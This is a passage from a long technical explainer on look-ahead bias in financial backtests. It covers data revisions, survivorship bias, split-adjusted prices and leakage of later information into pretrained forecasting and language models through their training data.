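The first sum keeps the trend close to the data and the second keeps it smooth. Every trend value depends on its neighbours on both sides, and therefore on the whole series. With only four observations and the OECD's λ of about 133,108, the trend is practically a straight line. Suppose the first three months of a component are 100, 101 and 102, which lie on a line, so month 3 is exactly on trend. If month 4 is 97, the best line through all four points passes through 99.6 in month 3, and the deviation for month 3 becomes +2.4. Month 3 now looks like a peak only because of the later fall. A model trained on the new history can learn that a high reading comes before a fall. This is the same error as smoothing a whole price series before a backtest, except that the data publisher makes it.

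### The right row and the wrong number

Croushore and Stark compiled the average annual growth of US business investment as the official accounts recorded it in different years:

| Period described | 1985 vintage | 1991 vintage | 1995 vintage | 1999 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1974 to end of 1979 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| End of 1979 to end of 1984 | 4.6% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
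| End of 1984 to end of 1989 | – | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| End of 1989 to end of 1994 | – | – | 5.7% | 2.7% |

A forecaster at the end of 1995 would have read the 1995 column, in which investment had recently grown by 5.7% a year. A researcher who downloaded the series in 1999 and simulated the same forecast would have given the model 2.7% instead. The 2.7% is in the correct row, and that row covers a period that ended before the forecast origin, so a causal mask doesn't block it and a split at the end of 1995 puts it in the training set. Delaying each row until its original release date doesn't help either, because the first version was public by the end of 1995. Under Fonseca's criterion, the 2.7% has an availability date in the late 1990s, but a file with one column of values can't record that date.

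To measure how much data revisions affect a backtest, a researcher can run it twice, once on the revised data and once on the data as first published. The rule, the code and the trading costs stay the same, so any difference in the result comes from the revisions.

### A strategy that avoided the 2020 crash in hindsight

BestFolio, which sells access to investment strategies, reran one of its backtests with data as first published after a subscriber had done so. *A subscriber caught our backtest using data from the future* (2026) describes the strategy, which reads OECD leading indicators for 17 countries and moves between a risky and a defensive portfolio. The original backtest never used an indicator before its release date, but it used today's values for every past month instead of those first published.

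The company replayed the strategy from mid-2018 on both versions of the data. With revised data, the Sharpe ratio was 1.19 and the worst loss from a peak was 11%. With the data as first published, the ratio was 0.82 and the worst loss was 34%, about the same risk as holding the share index. The choice between risky and defensive differed in 19% of months, or roughly 18 months in eight years. The strategy avoided the crash of 2020 only with revised data; with the data as first published, it stayed in shares throughout the fall. It avoided losses on bonds in 2022 with both versions, which produced the same signal.

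BestFolio had a commercial reason to prefer the higher figure, so its correction is credible evidence that the original was too high, but the size of the error is less certain. A Sharpe ratio measured over eight years has a standard error of roughly 0.35, almost as large as the gap between the two versions. The comparison is more precise than this standard error implies because both versions were tested on the same market, but a single crash still has a large influence on the result.

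The OECD working paper *Current Period Performance of OECD Composite Leading Indicators (CLIs)* describes the revisions as rather small for most countries. In almost all of them, the sign of the indicator's growth was the same a month after the first estimate about 90% of the time. This is compatible with the backtest result, because the paper covers one month of revisions and the backtest contained up to eight years of them. A strategy that moves its whole portfolio when a signal crosses a threshold can also turn a small revision into a large difference in return.

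### Three decades of reruns with leading indexes

Economists have long made this comparison. *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (Diebold and Rudebusch, 1991) tested how well the US index of leading indicators predicts output. Earlier evaluations had used the revised index. Diebold and Rudebusch used the provisional figures available at each past date and found that the index's predictions were substantially worse. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data* (Heij, van Dijk and Groenen, 2009) summarises their results for industrial production. The revised index improved forecasts considerably, but the version available in real time did not help, and a simple model based only on past production often did best.

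Heij and colleagues then repeated the exercise with 245 monthly vintages from 1989 to 2009 and got the opposite result. The index reduced the mean squared error of real-time production forecasts by 10 to 15%, and a different way of combining its ten components reduced it by 15 to 20%. All their forecasting methods still did considerably better on revised data, so a backtest on those data would have overstated their accuracy even though the index was useful.

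Part of the disagreement may come from the design of the 1991 test. According to Heij and colleagues, Diebold and Rudebusch used provisional figures for the index but final figures for past production. *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), the published version of the later study, argues that this common mixture hides the index's predictive power, because the simple model uses revised data while the index is unrevised. Using first-published data for only some inputs can therefore make a useful predictor look worthless. The two studies also cover different decades, so the mixture may not explain the whole disagreement.

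*Predicting cyclical turning points with leading index in a Markov switching model* (1994) found that real-time and revised data gave almost the same predictions of turning points, except for the peak in November 1973.

### How revisions create predictability in bond returns

Ghysels and colleagues studied bond returns, which are closer to what a trading model forecasts. Earlier researchers had found that revised economic data predict US government bond returns over the next year, beyond what current bond yields already predict.

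A revised figure can appear to predict returns even if nothing does. Split the final figure for month t into what investors expected at t and a surprise e, and let ε be the part of the next year's return that they could not foresee. If the true effect of the expected figure is zero, a regression of returns on the final figure converges to the slope

$$\hat\gamma\;\to\;\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon_{t+12},\,e_t)}{\operatorname{Var}(x_{t|T})}$$

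Suppose the economy turns out weaker than investors thought. Bond prices rise over the following months, and the statistics office later lowers its figure for month t. The unexpected revision and the bond return are then correlated, so a regression on revised data finds a relationship that no investor could have used. With first prints, the slope converges to zero when returns are not predictable, as it should. When returns are predictable, a regression on first prints tends to understate what investors could have predicted, because investors can anticipate some revisions that first prints leave out.

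Ghysels and colleagues combined their 68 series into one factor, which mainly follows the business cycle. They built it once from revised data and once from data available at the time. The benchmark model used only the gaps between bond yields of different maturities. R² is the share of the variation in returns that a model explains within the 1982 to 2007 sample, adjusted for the number of inputs. The error ratio is the squared error of a model's forecasts from 1995 onwards divided by the benchmark's.

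| Inputs | R², two-year bond | R², five-year bond | Error ratio, two-year | Error ratio, five-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield gaps only | 18% | 19% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yield gaps and revised factor | 26% | 24% | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Yield gaps and real-time factor | 21% | 21% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The factor built from revised data appeared to cut the forecast error for the two-year bond by 13%, but the factor that investors could have computed at the time cut it by 2%. The smaller gain is statistically significant, so the economic data had some predictive value.

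The clearest sign of hindsight is that revisions made more than a year after the first release improved the forecasts, even though they became public after the twelve-month investment had ended. Adding only these revisions to the yield gaps lowered the error ratio to 0.91 for the two-year bond and 0.92 for the five-year bond.

A similar gap can appear with a single data series. From 1990 to 2007, adding the revised monthly change in US employment raised the R² for the two-year bond from 17% to 37%, while adding the first release raised it only to 29%.

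In *Forecasting through the Rearview Mirror* (2018), Ghysels and colleagues conclude that real-time data substantially reduce the predictive power of economic variables. They also cite an opposite case from 2008, in which Molodtsova, Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell could predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark with real-time data but not with revised data.

### Accounts, ratings and prices

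Companies can restate their profits years later. In November 2001 Enron lowered the profits it had reported since 1997 by about 586 million dollars, and it filed for bankruptcy a few weeks later. If a database overwrites the original figures, a backtest for 2000 can compare Enron's share price with the lower profits, which had not yet been published. A model may then learn to avoid companies that look expensive relative to their restated profits. Rolf Banz and William Breen tested for this problem in 1986 by comparing the ordinary edition of Compustat, a database of company accounts, with a file they had collected from successive editions. The two led to different conclusions about whether shares with high earnings relative to their price outperform those of other companies of the same size.

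Vendors also rewrite records of past opinions, which should not need correcting. Alexander Ljungqvist, Christopher Malloy and Felicia Marston compared seven downloads, made between 2000 and 2007, of the I/B/E/S database of analysts' share recommendations. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the matching records changed from one download to the next, and the changes affected how profitable the recommendations appeared. Florian Berg, Kornelia Fabisik and Zacharias Sautner found similar rewriting in Refinitiv's environmental, social and governance ratings of companies. Higher-rated companies had better share performance in the rewritten history, but the researchers found no such link in the original ratings.

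The price of a past trade stays the same, but databases adjust price histories so that a share split doesn't look like a crash. BestFolio's statement that price data don't get revised is therefore true only of unadjusted prices. Apple closed at 702.10 dollars on 19 September 2012, but it split its shares seven for one in 2014 and four for one in 2020, so a split-adjusted history shows 25.08 dollars. A backtested rule that buys shares below 30 dollars would choose Apple in 2012 because of these later splits. Companies usually split their shares after large rises, so a low adjusted price is a hint that the share later did well.

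A stock split after the window multiplies every adjusted price in the window by the same factor. The leak therefore disappears if the model's inputs are returns, where the factor cancels, or if instance normalisation rescales each window by its own mean and standard deviation. Percentage returns on futures can still depend on later prices, because some databases join successive contracts into one series by adding the price gap between them to all earlier prices. If later joins add 50 points, an old move from 50 to 51 becomes a move from 100 to 101, and a gain of 2% becomes a gain of 1%.

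### Companies missing from the list

Chang and Lyu's choice of current index members introduced survivorship bias, which affects a model's training as well as its score. If half of all shares that lost 50% of their value later became worthless and the other half doubled, buying after such a fall would earn nothing on average. A dataset limited to surviving companies would include only the shares that doubled, so a sequence model trained on it would learn that large falls are followed by recoveries. The same false pattern would appear in the test period if the test shares were chosen from the same list.

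Index membership lists can also leak future information into a backtest. Tesla joined the S&P 500 on 21 December 2020, after its share price had risen roughly eightfold that year. A 2020 backtest that uses the 2021 membership list can hold Tesla throughout the rise before it joined.

Even data that include failed companies may lack their last and worst returns. Tyler Shumway found in 1997 that CRSP, the standard academic database of US share prices, omitted many final returns of companies that exchanges had removed for poor performance. These returns averaged about −30% on the New York and American exchanges. In 1999, Shumway and Vincent Warther estimated an average of about −55% for Nasdaq. Once they included such losses, small Nasdaq companies no longer appeared to outperform large ones.

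### What is known about sequence models

Few researchers have trained neural or sequence models on both first-published and revised data and published the difference. The reruns above used trading rules and mostly linear models. The word "vintage" also has another meaning in recent work on pretrained models. Chen and colleagues use it for a model whose training data end in a given year, and their models take returns as inputs, which statistics offices do not revise.

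A flexible network could exploit revisions more than a linear model does, because it can combine many revised series and learn patterns that occur only in corrected data. Its performance could also drop more in live use, where the latest inputs are always figures as first published. There are no reliable estimates of either effect yet. Networks that use only share prices avoid the problem of revised economic statistics, but not survivorship bias.

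Revisions also interfere with the efficient training method described earlier, in which a masked model forecasts from every position in a window. The method assumes that moving one month ahead adds a row and leaves the earlier rows unchanged. With revised series, each new vintage can change every earlier row. Forecasters in March 2015 and April 2015 may therefore have different values for the same past months, so one window cannot serve both.

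A developer can avoid this by building a separate window for each forecast origin, but that gives up most of the saving in computation. The developer can instead train only on first-published figures. These never change, so the mask works as intended, but the model misses corrections that were already public, such as the corrected 2014 figures available to a forecaster in April 2015. In work on output forecasts, Evan Koenig, Sheila Dolmas and Jeremy Piger argued that each training example should contain the latest estimates available at its date.

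Using the newest vintage available at the time for all training examples leaks nothing, but the vintage's older rows have gone through years of correction and its latest rows have not. The model therefore learns from corrected figures and then has to forecast from uncorrected ones.

### When revisions hardly matter

Croushore and Stark forecast US output growth over the next year with a model that used only past growth, starting from 1965 and adding a quarter at a time. The root mean squared error was 2.38 percentage points with real-time data and 2.40 with the 1999 vintage, so revised data gave no advantage. Over separate five-year periods, the two errors differed by around 0.2. They attributed the similarity in the overall errors to such a model making errors much larger than the revisions, and doubted that the result would extend to other kinds of model. Stark and Croushore later warned,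 in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2002), that the measured error can be deceptively low with the latest data.

Revisions also vary in size between series. Interest rates are never revised, and consumer prices change only through seasonal adjustment or a new base year. Heij and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the first and final figures for monthly growth in industrial production, but only 0.55 for an index of current economic conditions.

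When the outcome is an economic statistic, the researcher must also choose which version to score forecasts against. Croushore and Stark tried the 1999 figures, the figures published a year after the forecast period, and the last figures before the next major redefinition. The errors ranged from 2.38 to 2.85, a much larger difference than the one between real-time and revised inputs. Scoring against a later version is legitimate because the label lies in the future anyway, but training labels have to come from a vintage that existed at the forecast origin.

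### Rebuilding the past

A point-in-time table has a row for each version of a figure, with the period it describes, the release date and the value. For each period, the backtest selects the version with the latest release date that is no later than the forecast origin. Suppose an office published January's growth as 0.4% on 16 February, changed it to 0.1% on 17 March and to −0.3% on 28 July. A forecast on 1 March reads 0.4%, one on 20 March reads 0.1%, and one on 10 February has no figure for January. (Programs can check the release dates automatically.)

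A monthly series that starts now and runs for 20 years has 240 values in its last vintage, but a table of all its vintages has 28,920. Old versions are harder to find than to store. Croushore and Stark worked on their archive for eight years, with students typing in figures from old publications. They often had to work out whether a number had come out in the second or third week of a month. The archive has one snapshot per quarter, on the 15th of the middle month, so it can't show what a daily trader knew between snapshots.

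Free archives cover many economic series. ALFRED, the archive of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, keeps dated versions, or vintages, of the series in the bank's main database. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* continues the work of Croushore and Stark and offers complete vintages, as well as the first, second and third releases of selected variables. The Dallas Fed's *Real-time historical dataset for the OECD* has quarterly vintages from 1962 to 1998, taken from printed volumes. Researchers can join them to the OECD's monthly vintages, which start in January 1999.

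Coverage of data as first published is thin before the 1980s. Ghysels and colleagues started in 1982 with 68 series, whereas an earlier study with revised data used 131 economic and financial series from 1964. Ghysels and colleagues therefore had 18 fewer years of history, which matters even more for a neural network than for a regression.

The SEC's public filing system keeps companies' financial reports as they were submitted, back to the mid-1990s. A researcher can extract the original figures from there or pay a vendor that has already done so. To avoid survivorship bias, the researcher also needs dated lists of index members and the final returns of companies that left the market.

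Where no archive exists, many researchers apply a reporting lag, such as the one-quarter delay for GDP in the comparison of Transformers and older methods described earlier. A lag keeps the model from using a figure before its release, but the figure may still include later corrections. Waiting for the corrections to finish is impractical, since Heij and colleagues found that growth rates were still being revised ten years or more after the period they covered.

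BestFolio did not correct its backtest for the years before 2018 because, it wrote, no public archive of the earlier indicators existed. But the OECD says its revisions database holds the indicators as originally published from February 1999 onwards. Rerunning the backtest on that data could cover the market falls of 2000 to 2002 and 2008, and would show whether the escape from the 2020 crash was the only one that depended on hindsight.

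## Pretrained models whose training data postdate the forecast

A backtest that uses only data as first published can still contain later information, because the model may have been trained on data from after the forecast date. A pretrained model released in 2026 was usually trained on data from as late as 2025 or 2026, and no 2010 version of it exists. A researcher testing how well it would have forecast in 2010 therefore feeds 2010 data to the current weights.

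For such a test to be valid, both the last input and the training cutoff τ must be no later than the forecast origin t. The earlier example from Chen and colleagues, a January 2010 forecast by a model trained through 2015, fails the second condition. A perfect causal mask makes no difference, because the returns of 2012 were never in the window. They reach the forecast through the weights θ. For a return x from day s, the total effect on the forecast is

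$$\frac{d\hat{y}_t}{dx_s}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_s}}_{\text{through the window}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{\partial\theta_\tau}{\partial x_s}}_{\text{through the weights}}$$

Returns after day t have no effect on the forecast through the window, but every return up to day τ generally affects it through the weights, because training adjusted the weights to reduce the error on that return.

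A walk-forward test that covers only the researcher's own training doesn't remove this effect. For example, if a researcher takes a model pretrained on data through 2024 and retrains its last layer for each year from 2010 to 2020, the layers below still contain what they learned from later years. The same weights leak nothing into a forecast made after 2024, so the leak depends on both the model and the forecast date.

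### A crash learned from another market

A language model trained on later news can recall an outcome when a prompt mentions the company and date, because news articles name the company, the date and what happened together. A numerical model typically receives a row of returns without a name or date, so it has much less to recall, but it can learn from one series a pattern that also appeared in another at the same time.

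*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on the DAX, the main German share index, through the crash of early 2020. When tested on the S&P 500 for the same months, the model can reproduce the shape of the crash without being trained on any American data, because the pandemic hit both markets at once.

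They tested the idea by training small Transformers from scratch on 484 series, including seven share indices such as the DAX and the Nikkei 225. The index data ended in December 2019 in one version of the training set and in December 2020 in the other. Neither version included the S&P 500. In the test period up to 1 May 2020, the models trained with the extra year had a mean absolute error of about 190 on the S&P 500, against 217 for the others, and they did better in eight of ten training runs. For the rest of the test period, the errors were almost equal, at 108.3 and 108.7.

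The 12% gain came from roughly 1,600 of more than 205,000 training observations. But the experiment covers one crash and one test index, and the ten runs differ only in their random seeds. The extra year may also have taught the models what crashes generally look like, which would help with any crash. A transport experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, which Meyer and colleagues describe, shows a larger effect under near-ideal conditions. They forecast Madrid's metro ridership with a model trained on bus, train and road traffic. Extending those training series through the test period cut the error from 439 to 248.

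### Benchmarks that other models have trained on

A developer can also train a model directly on test data without noticing. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 published time-series foundation models and found 401 datasets. Only 6% of them, about two dozen, had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. The others can't be used to compare all 22 models fairly. For example, one series of Australian electricity demand was used to train Lag-Llama and Timer, and as supposedly unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM.

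Checking for overlap by dataset name is unreliable because people rename, rescale and resample datasets when they share them. One electricity dataset appears as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL" in different collections. Chronos's pretraining data include solar power output from every US state, and GIFT-Eval, the benchmark in the normalisation experiments described earlier, tests models on Alabama's solar output at other time intervals. Meyer and colleagues argue that researchers should treat different frequencies of the same series as dependent. This means that holding out the daily S&P 500 does little to prevent leakage if the training data contain the weekly series.

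### Language models that recall a share's move

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan of 765 million dollars to make drug ingredients, and its shares traded about 318% higher the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the share had gone up or down, with "unknown" also allowed as an answer. The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

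They define a model's recall of a company on a given date as the probability it assigns to the two definite answers:

$$L=P_{\text{up}}+P_{\text{down}}$$

The query contains no news, so a definite answer can come only from training. It was run for 91,357 headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. The model put nearly all the probability on "unknown" in about 42% of cases, and L was at least 0.95 in about 23%. The model's training data end in December 2023, and L stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries about 2024.

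Because a confident answer can still be wrong, Gao and colleagues tested whether the difference between the two probabilities, P_up − P_down, predicted the next day's return. An increase in this difference from 0 to 1 was associated with a return 0.26 percentage points higher (t = 3.53). All of this predictive power came from cases with high recall. This is strong evidence that the model had memorized real outcomes, since the prompt contained no information that could support a forecast.

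It is harder to show that these memories influence forecasts made from news. In the usual backtest, the model reads a headline and rates it as good, neutral or bad for the share, which gives a signal s of +1, 0 or −1. Gao and colleagues estimated

$$r_{i,t+1}=\beta_1 s_{i,t}+\beta_2 L_{i,t+1}+\beta_3\,(s_{i,t}\times L_{i,t+1})+\epsilon_{i,t+1}$$

where r is the next day's return of company i. If β₃ is positive, the ratings predict better where the model recalls more. On average, a one-step better rating went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. One standard deviation more recall added 0.067 points, or about 32% of that effect. In a second test, the model used transcripts of earnings calls to forecast companies' investment two quarters ahead, and recall added about 12%.

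In both tests β₃ was no longer significant after the training cutoff. This is weak confirmation, because L was practically zero for every company in 2024, and a regression can't measure the effect of a variable that doesn't vary. A positive β₃ before the cutoff could also arise without contamination, because the model recalls most about companies and years with heavy news coverage, such as 2020, and headlines may have moved prices more in those cases. Gao and colleagues present the test as a way to detect contamination and do not estimate its amount.

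### The same language model with different cutoffs

A better way to measure the amount of leakage is to train the same kind of model several times with different cutoffs. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve language models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text collected no later than its year. Instruction data can also leak later information, because people or newer models usually write it. Yan and colleagues made theirs from each year's own documents, using only words from the source document and a fixed list of words such as conjunctions and pronouns.

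They had the models rate 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the clean test, each model rated only headlines from the year after its training data ended. In the leaky test, the model trained up to 2024 rated all the headlines. Each day, a portfolio bought the shares with good news and bet against those with bad news. They repeated the comparison with two versions of a family of larger dated models, which have 4 billion parameters and come from *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, 2026).

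| Model | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, leaky |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| Kelly and colleagues, base | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| Kelly and colleagues, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Training on later data raised the ratio in each case, by 4% to 70%. ChronoGPT, a third family of dated models, showed no consistent gain, and its forecasts were weak throughout.

Yan and colleagues also split the leaky signal into the clean signal and the difference between the two, then regressed returns on both parts. For DatedGPT, a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference was associated with an extra return of 0.264 percentage points, which they call the look-ahead premium. However, two models given the same headline make different mistakes, so adding a second model's signal usually improves a forecast even if that signal contains no future information. Replacing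 the 2024 model with an older clean version would show how much of the premium comes from adding a second signal alone. The rise in the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 is the more direct measure of leakage.

### Why a drop after the cutoff proves little

Many researchers can't train dated models, so they compare a model's results before and after its training cutoff. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) did this with AI agents that trade five large American technology shares once a month. Holding the five shares gained 25.3% from April to September 2021, which lies within the training data of the ordinary models, and 24.8% from July to December 2024. The table shows each strategy's return minus the gain from holding the shares over the same period, in percentage points.

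| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents using DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Agents using Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Agents using Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Agents using Pitinf-Large, trained to January 2020 | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Three-month momentum | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Three-month reversal | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random portfolio weights | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

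The ordinary models lost their advantage while the dated commercial model kept its advantage, as one would expect if memory produced the 2021 gains. But the random weights, which have no memory, also did 10 points worse in 2024. Two half-years with similar overall gains can still favour very different trades. Benhenda calls the study a proof of concept and recommends using at least 20 to 30 shares and four or more periods.

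Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this problem goes beyond small samples. They scored five leading models on prediction-market questions, such as whether an event would happen by a given date. Every question was settled at least 30 days after the model's training cutoff, so none of the answers could be in its training data. Four of the five still did noticeably better on the earlier questions. A model's knowledge is more relevant to the months just after its cutoff than to later ones, so its scores decline even if it has memorised none of the answers.

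A model's backtest score on questions from before its training cutoff is the sum of its real forecasting skill, which varies with time, and leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that adding more questions can never separate the two. That requires outside information, such as a control model without leakage whose skill changes with time in the same way.

They also derive how much a partial memory is worth. Let P be an honest probability forecast and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Suppose leaked information pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w)(P − Y), so the squared error falls by

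$$(P-Y)^2-(1-w)^2(P-Y)^2=(P-Y)^2\,w(2-w)$$

If the honest forecast is 0.4 and the event happens, the squared error is 0.36. A pull of one half moves the forecast to 0.7 and reduces the error by three quarters, to 0.09. The formula also implies that leakage reduces error most on outcomes that an honest forecaster would have got badly wrong.

Zhang and Stadie continued training two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens, which included short news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. Squared error did not improve on questions without planted documents. It fell by about 0.01 with one document, about 0.04 with sixteen and 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, the reduction was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest.

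They then looked for a sudden change in the accuracy of current models at their cutoffs, since accuracy without leakage should change gradually. Only GPT-5.5 showed one, a jump of 0.078 in squared error at its cutoff in December 2025. That estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The tests of the other models would have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, so they don't show that those models are free of leakage.

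### Numerical models that did worse with later data

Chen and colleagues obtained the opposite result with numerical models. They used three versions of Chronos and two of TimesFM, which Rahimikia and colleagues had trained from scratch, once for each year-end, on the daily returns of individual companies. Chen and colleagues applied these models without further training to the monthly returns of the US share market and 13 others, at horizons of one, three, six and twelve months. The forecasts start in 2001.

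For a forecast of March 2010, the clean version is trained through December 2009. Chen and colleagues compared it with the versions trained through 2010, 2011 and 2012, giving every version the same past returns as input. They first checked that the clean versions had some skill, because comparing two useless forecasts would mean little. The smallest Chronos model had a squared error 3.5% below that of a simple historical average at one month, and 15.1% below it at six months.

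Later training data changed the forecasts considerably and mostly made them worse. For the larger TimesFM model, replacing the clean version with the next year's reversed the predicted direction of the US market in 27.9% of months at the one-month horizon. For the US market, the squared error averaged over the three later versions was higher than the clean version's in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and horizon. The median increase was 5.94% of the historical average's squared error.

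The error rose when the training data first reached the year of the forecast. In the March 2010 example, moving from the version trained through 2008 to the one trained through 2009 adds a year of legitimate data. Such steps lowered the error by 0.72 points on average, while the next step, in this example to the version trained through 2010, raised it by 5.65 points. In the other 13 markets, the first step lowered the error by 0.85 points and the second raised it by 5.71.

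Chen and colleagues also let a simulated investor divide money between shares and a risk-free asset according to the one-month forecasts. They measured the result by the certainty-equivalent return, the risk-free return the investor would find just as attractive as the risky portfolio. Using the later versions lowered this return by a median of 1.77 percentage points a year in the US and 2.14 points elsewhere. The investor did worse with the later versions in 56 of the 65 combinations of foreign market and model. These figures exclude trading costs.

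The results depended on the training data. Rahimikia and colleagues had trained one set of models on American companies, a second on companies worldwide, and a third on the worldwide data plus factor series, which are returns of portfolios built around characteristics such as size. The table shows the median effect of using later versions, as a percentage of the historical average's squared error. Positive numbers mean that later data helped.

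| Training data | US market | Combinations that improved | 13 other markets | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | −5.94 | 2 of 20 | −5.19 | 0 of 20 |
| Companies worldwide | +1.37 | 12 of 20 | −0.16 | 9 of 20 |
| Worldwide plus factors | −3.64 | 7 of 20 | +0.35 | 11 of 20 |

Part of the difference may come from how accurate the clean models already were. For the US market, the clean models trained on American companies were the most accurate in 16 of 20 combinations, so their accuracy had further to fall when later data was added. A model can also improve on a weaker clean model and still forecast less accurately than a stronger one.

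### When a change in the forecast helps

Chen and colleagues explain the losses with a simple identity. Let e be the error of the clean forecast, meaning the outcome minus the forecast, and let D be the amount by which the later version changes the forecast. The new error is e − D, so the reduction in squared error is

$$e^2-(e-D)^2=2eD-D^2$$

Suppose the clean forecast is 0.5% and the market returns 1.5%, so e is 1.0. A change D of +0.4 reduces the error to 0.6, and the squared error falls by 0.64. If the market returns −0.5% instead, the same change raises the squared error by 0.96. If both outcomes are equally likely, the squared error rises by 0.16 on average, which is D². Any change unrelated to the clean forecast's error raises the average squared error by the square of the change, and only changes that tend to be in the direction of the error can offset that increase.

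The condition for a gain is easier to see in relative terms. Let r be the typical size of the change divided by the typical size of the clean error, and let κ measure how well the two agree in direction, from −1 to 1. Then

$$\frac{E[2eD-D^2]}{E[e^2]}=2\kappa r-r^2,\qquad\text{which is positive only if }\kappa>\frac{r}{2}$$

In the US comparisons with versions trained one to three years later, r was 0.273, so κ had to exceed 0.137 for the later version to reduce squared error, but κ was −0.014. The changes in the forecast were over a quarter as large as the clean forecast's error and practically unrelated to it. With these values, the formula gives a squared error about 8% higher than the clean forecast's.

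Chance differences between separately trained models probably don't explain all of this. Replacing the clean version with one a year older changed the forecasts by a similar amount, but κ was 0.136, almost exactly the break-even value. The identity describes the loss but doesn't explain why the later versions' changes were so weakly related to the errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that relationships learned in later markets may fit earlier ones poorly.

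### Why the findings differ

The later versions that Chen and colleagues tested leak by Fonseca's criterion, even though their forecasts were mostly worse. Whether such a leak inflates the score depends on what the training data contain and what the forecaster gives the model.

Headlines about a named company make recall easy, but earnings calls make it harder, at least in forecasts of investment two quarters ahead. Gao and colleagues found strong recall (L of at least 0.95) in about 0.6% of those earnings-call forecasts, compared with about 23% for daily share prices. The models that Chen and colleagues tested had learned from daily returns of companies and then had to forecast monthly returns of whole markets, so they could not simply repeat a series from training. The experiment on the 2020 crash, by contrast, used training indices and a test index of the same kind, and they fell together.

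The test period also matters. In the crash experiment, a gain appeared only in the months around the crash, which fits Zhang and Stadie's result that leakage helps most with surprising outcomes. Chen and colleagues averaged over more than 20 years, and most of those months had no such shock.

In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), Glasserman and Lin had GPT-3.5 rate headlines from its training period, and the ratings predicted returns better after they removed the company names. They conclude that the model's general knowledge of a company distracted it from the news, and that this distraction hurt the predictions more than look-ahead helped them. Newer models may make better use of what they memorized.

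Therefore, no standard deduction can correct a leaky backtest. Subtracting 14% from a Sharpe ratio because DatedGPT gained that much would be wrong for ChronoGPT, and for many of the numerical models it would adjust the result in the wrong direction.

### Removing names and dates

The simplest safeguard is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date, but Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that models given such instructions still recalled later economic data. They also found that models could often identify a company from small clues in the text when its name was hidden.

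A more thorough method is entity neutering, developed by Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic. A language model repeatedly masks identifying terms and paraphrases the text until a separate model can no longer identify the company. According to a seminar abstract from the Universidad de Chile, they applied it to more than 500,000 financial news articles, after which ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than by chance. For these articles, the sentiment a model extracted from the original and neutered text agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well.

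That suggests recall added little to simple sentiment ratings in this sample, in line with the modest effects for news in the other studies. The method suits tasks where the tone of a text matters more than the company's identity, but it is a poor fit for forecasts that depend on knowing the company's products, competitors or debts, because it removes that context along with the clues. Details in the text can also indicate its period even when the company is unnamed. An article about closed factories and a shortage of masks points to 2020, and the model may then use what it learned about how markets recovered.

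### Correcting the model's output

Other researchers leave the text alone and adjust the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers. *FinCAD*, the method in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), combines a prompt designed to bring out historical knowledge with context-aware decoding, a technique that contrasts a model's answers under two prompts. In its general form, the corrected probability of an answer a is

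$$\tilde{P}(a)\;\propto\;\frac{P(a\mid\text{news})^{1+\alpha}}{P(a\mid\text{memory})^{\alpha}}$$

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the model gives "up" a probability of 0.7 after reading the news, and 0.9 when the prompt asks only for its memory. With α = 0.5, the corrected probability of "up" is 0.54. Most of the apparent confidence has gone.

The method needs no new training, but it can overcorrect. If the model would have rated the news at 0.7 without any memory of what followed, the lower figure is the worse forecast. *FinCAD* also uses data from after the cutoff to set the scale of its correction. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) notes that nobody has evaluated a version with this scale fixed in advance.

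In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025), Merchant and Levy train two small models, one on the information the large model should forget and the other on the information it should keep. They use the difference between the two to adjust the large model's output. A researcher has to decide in advance what belongs in each training set, which is easy for a list of earnings figures but hard for everything that happened after 2015.

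### Dated models

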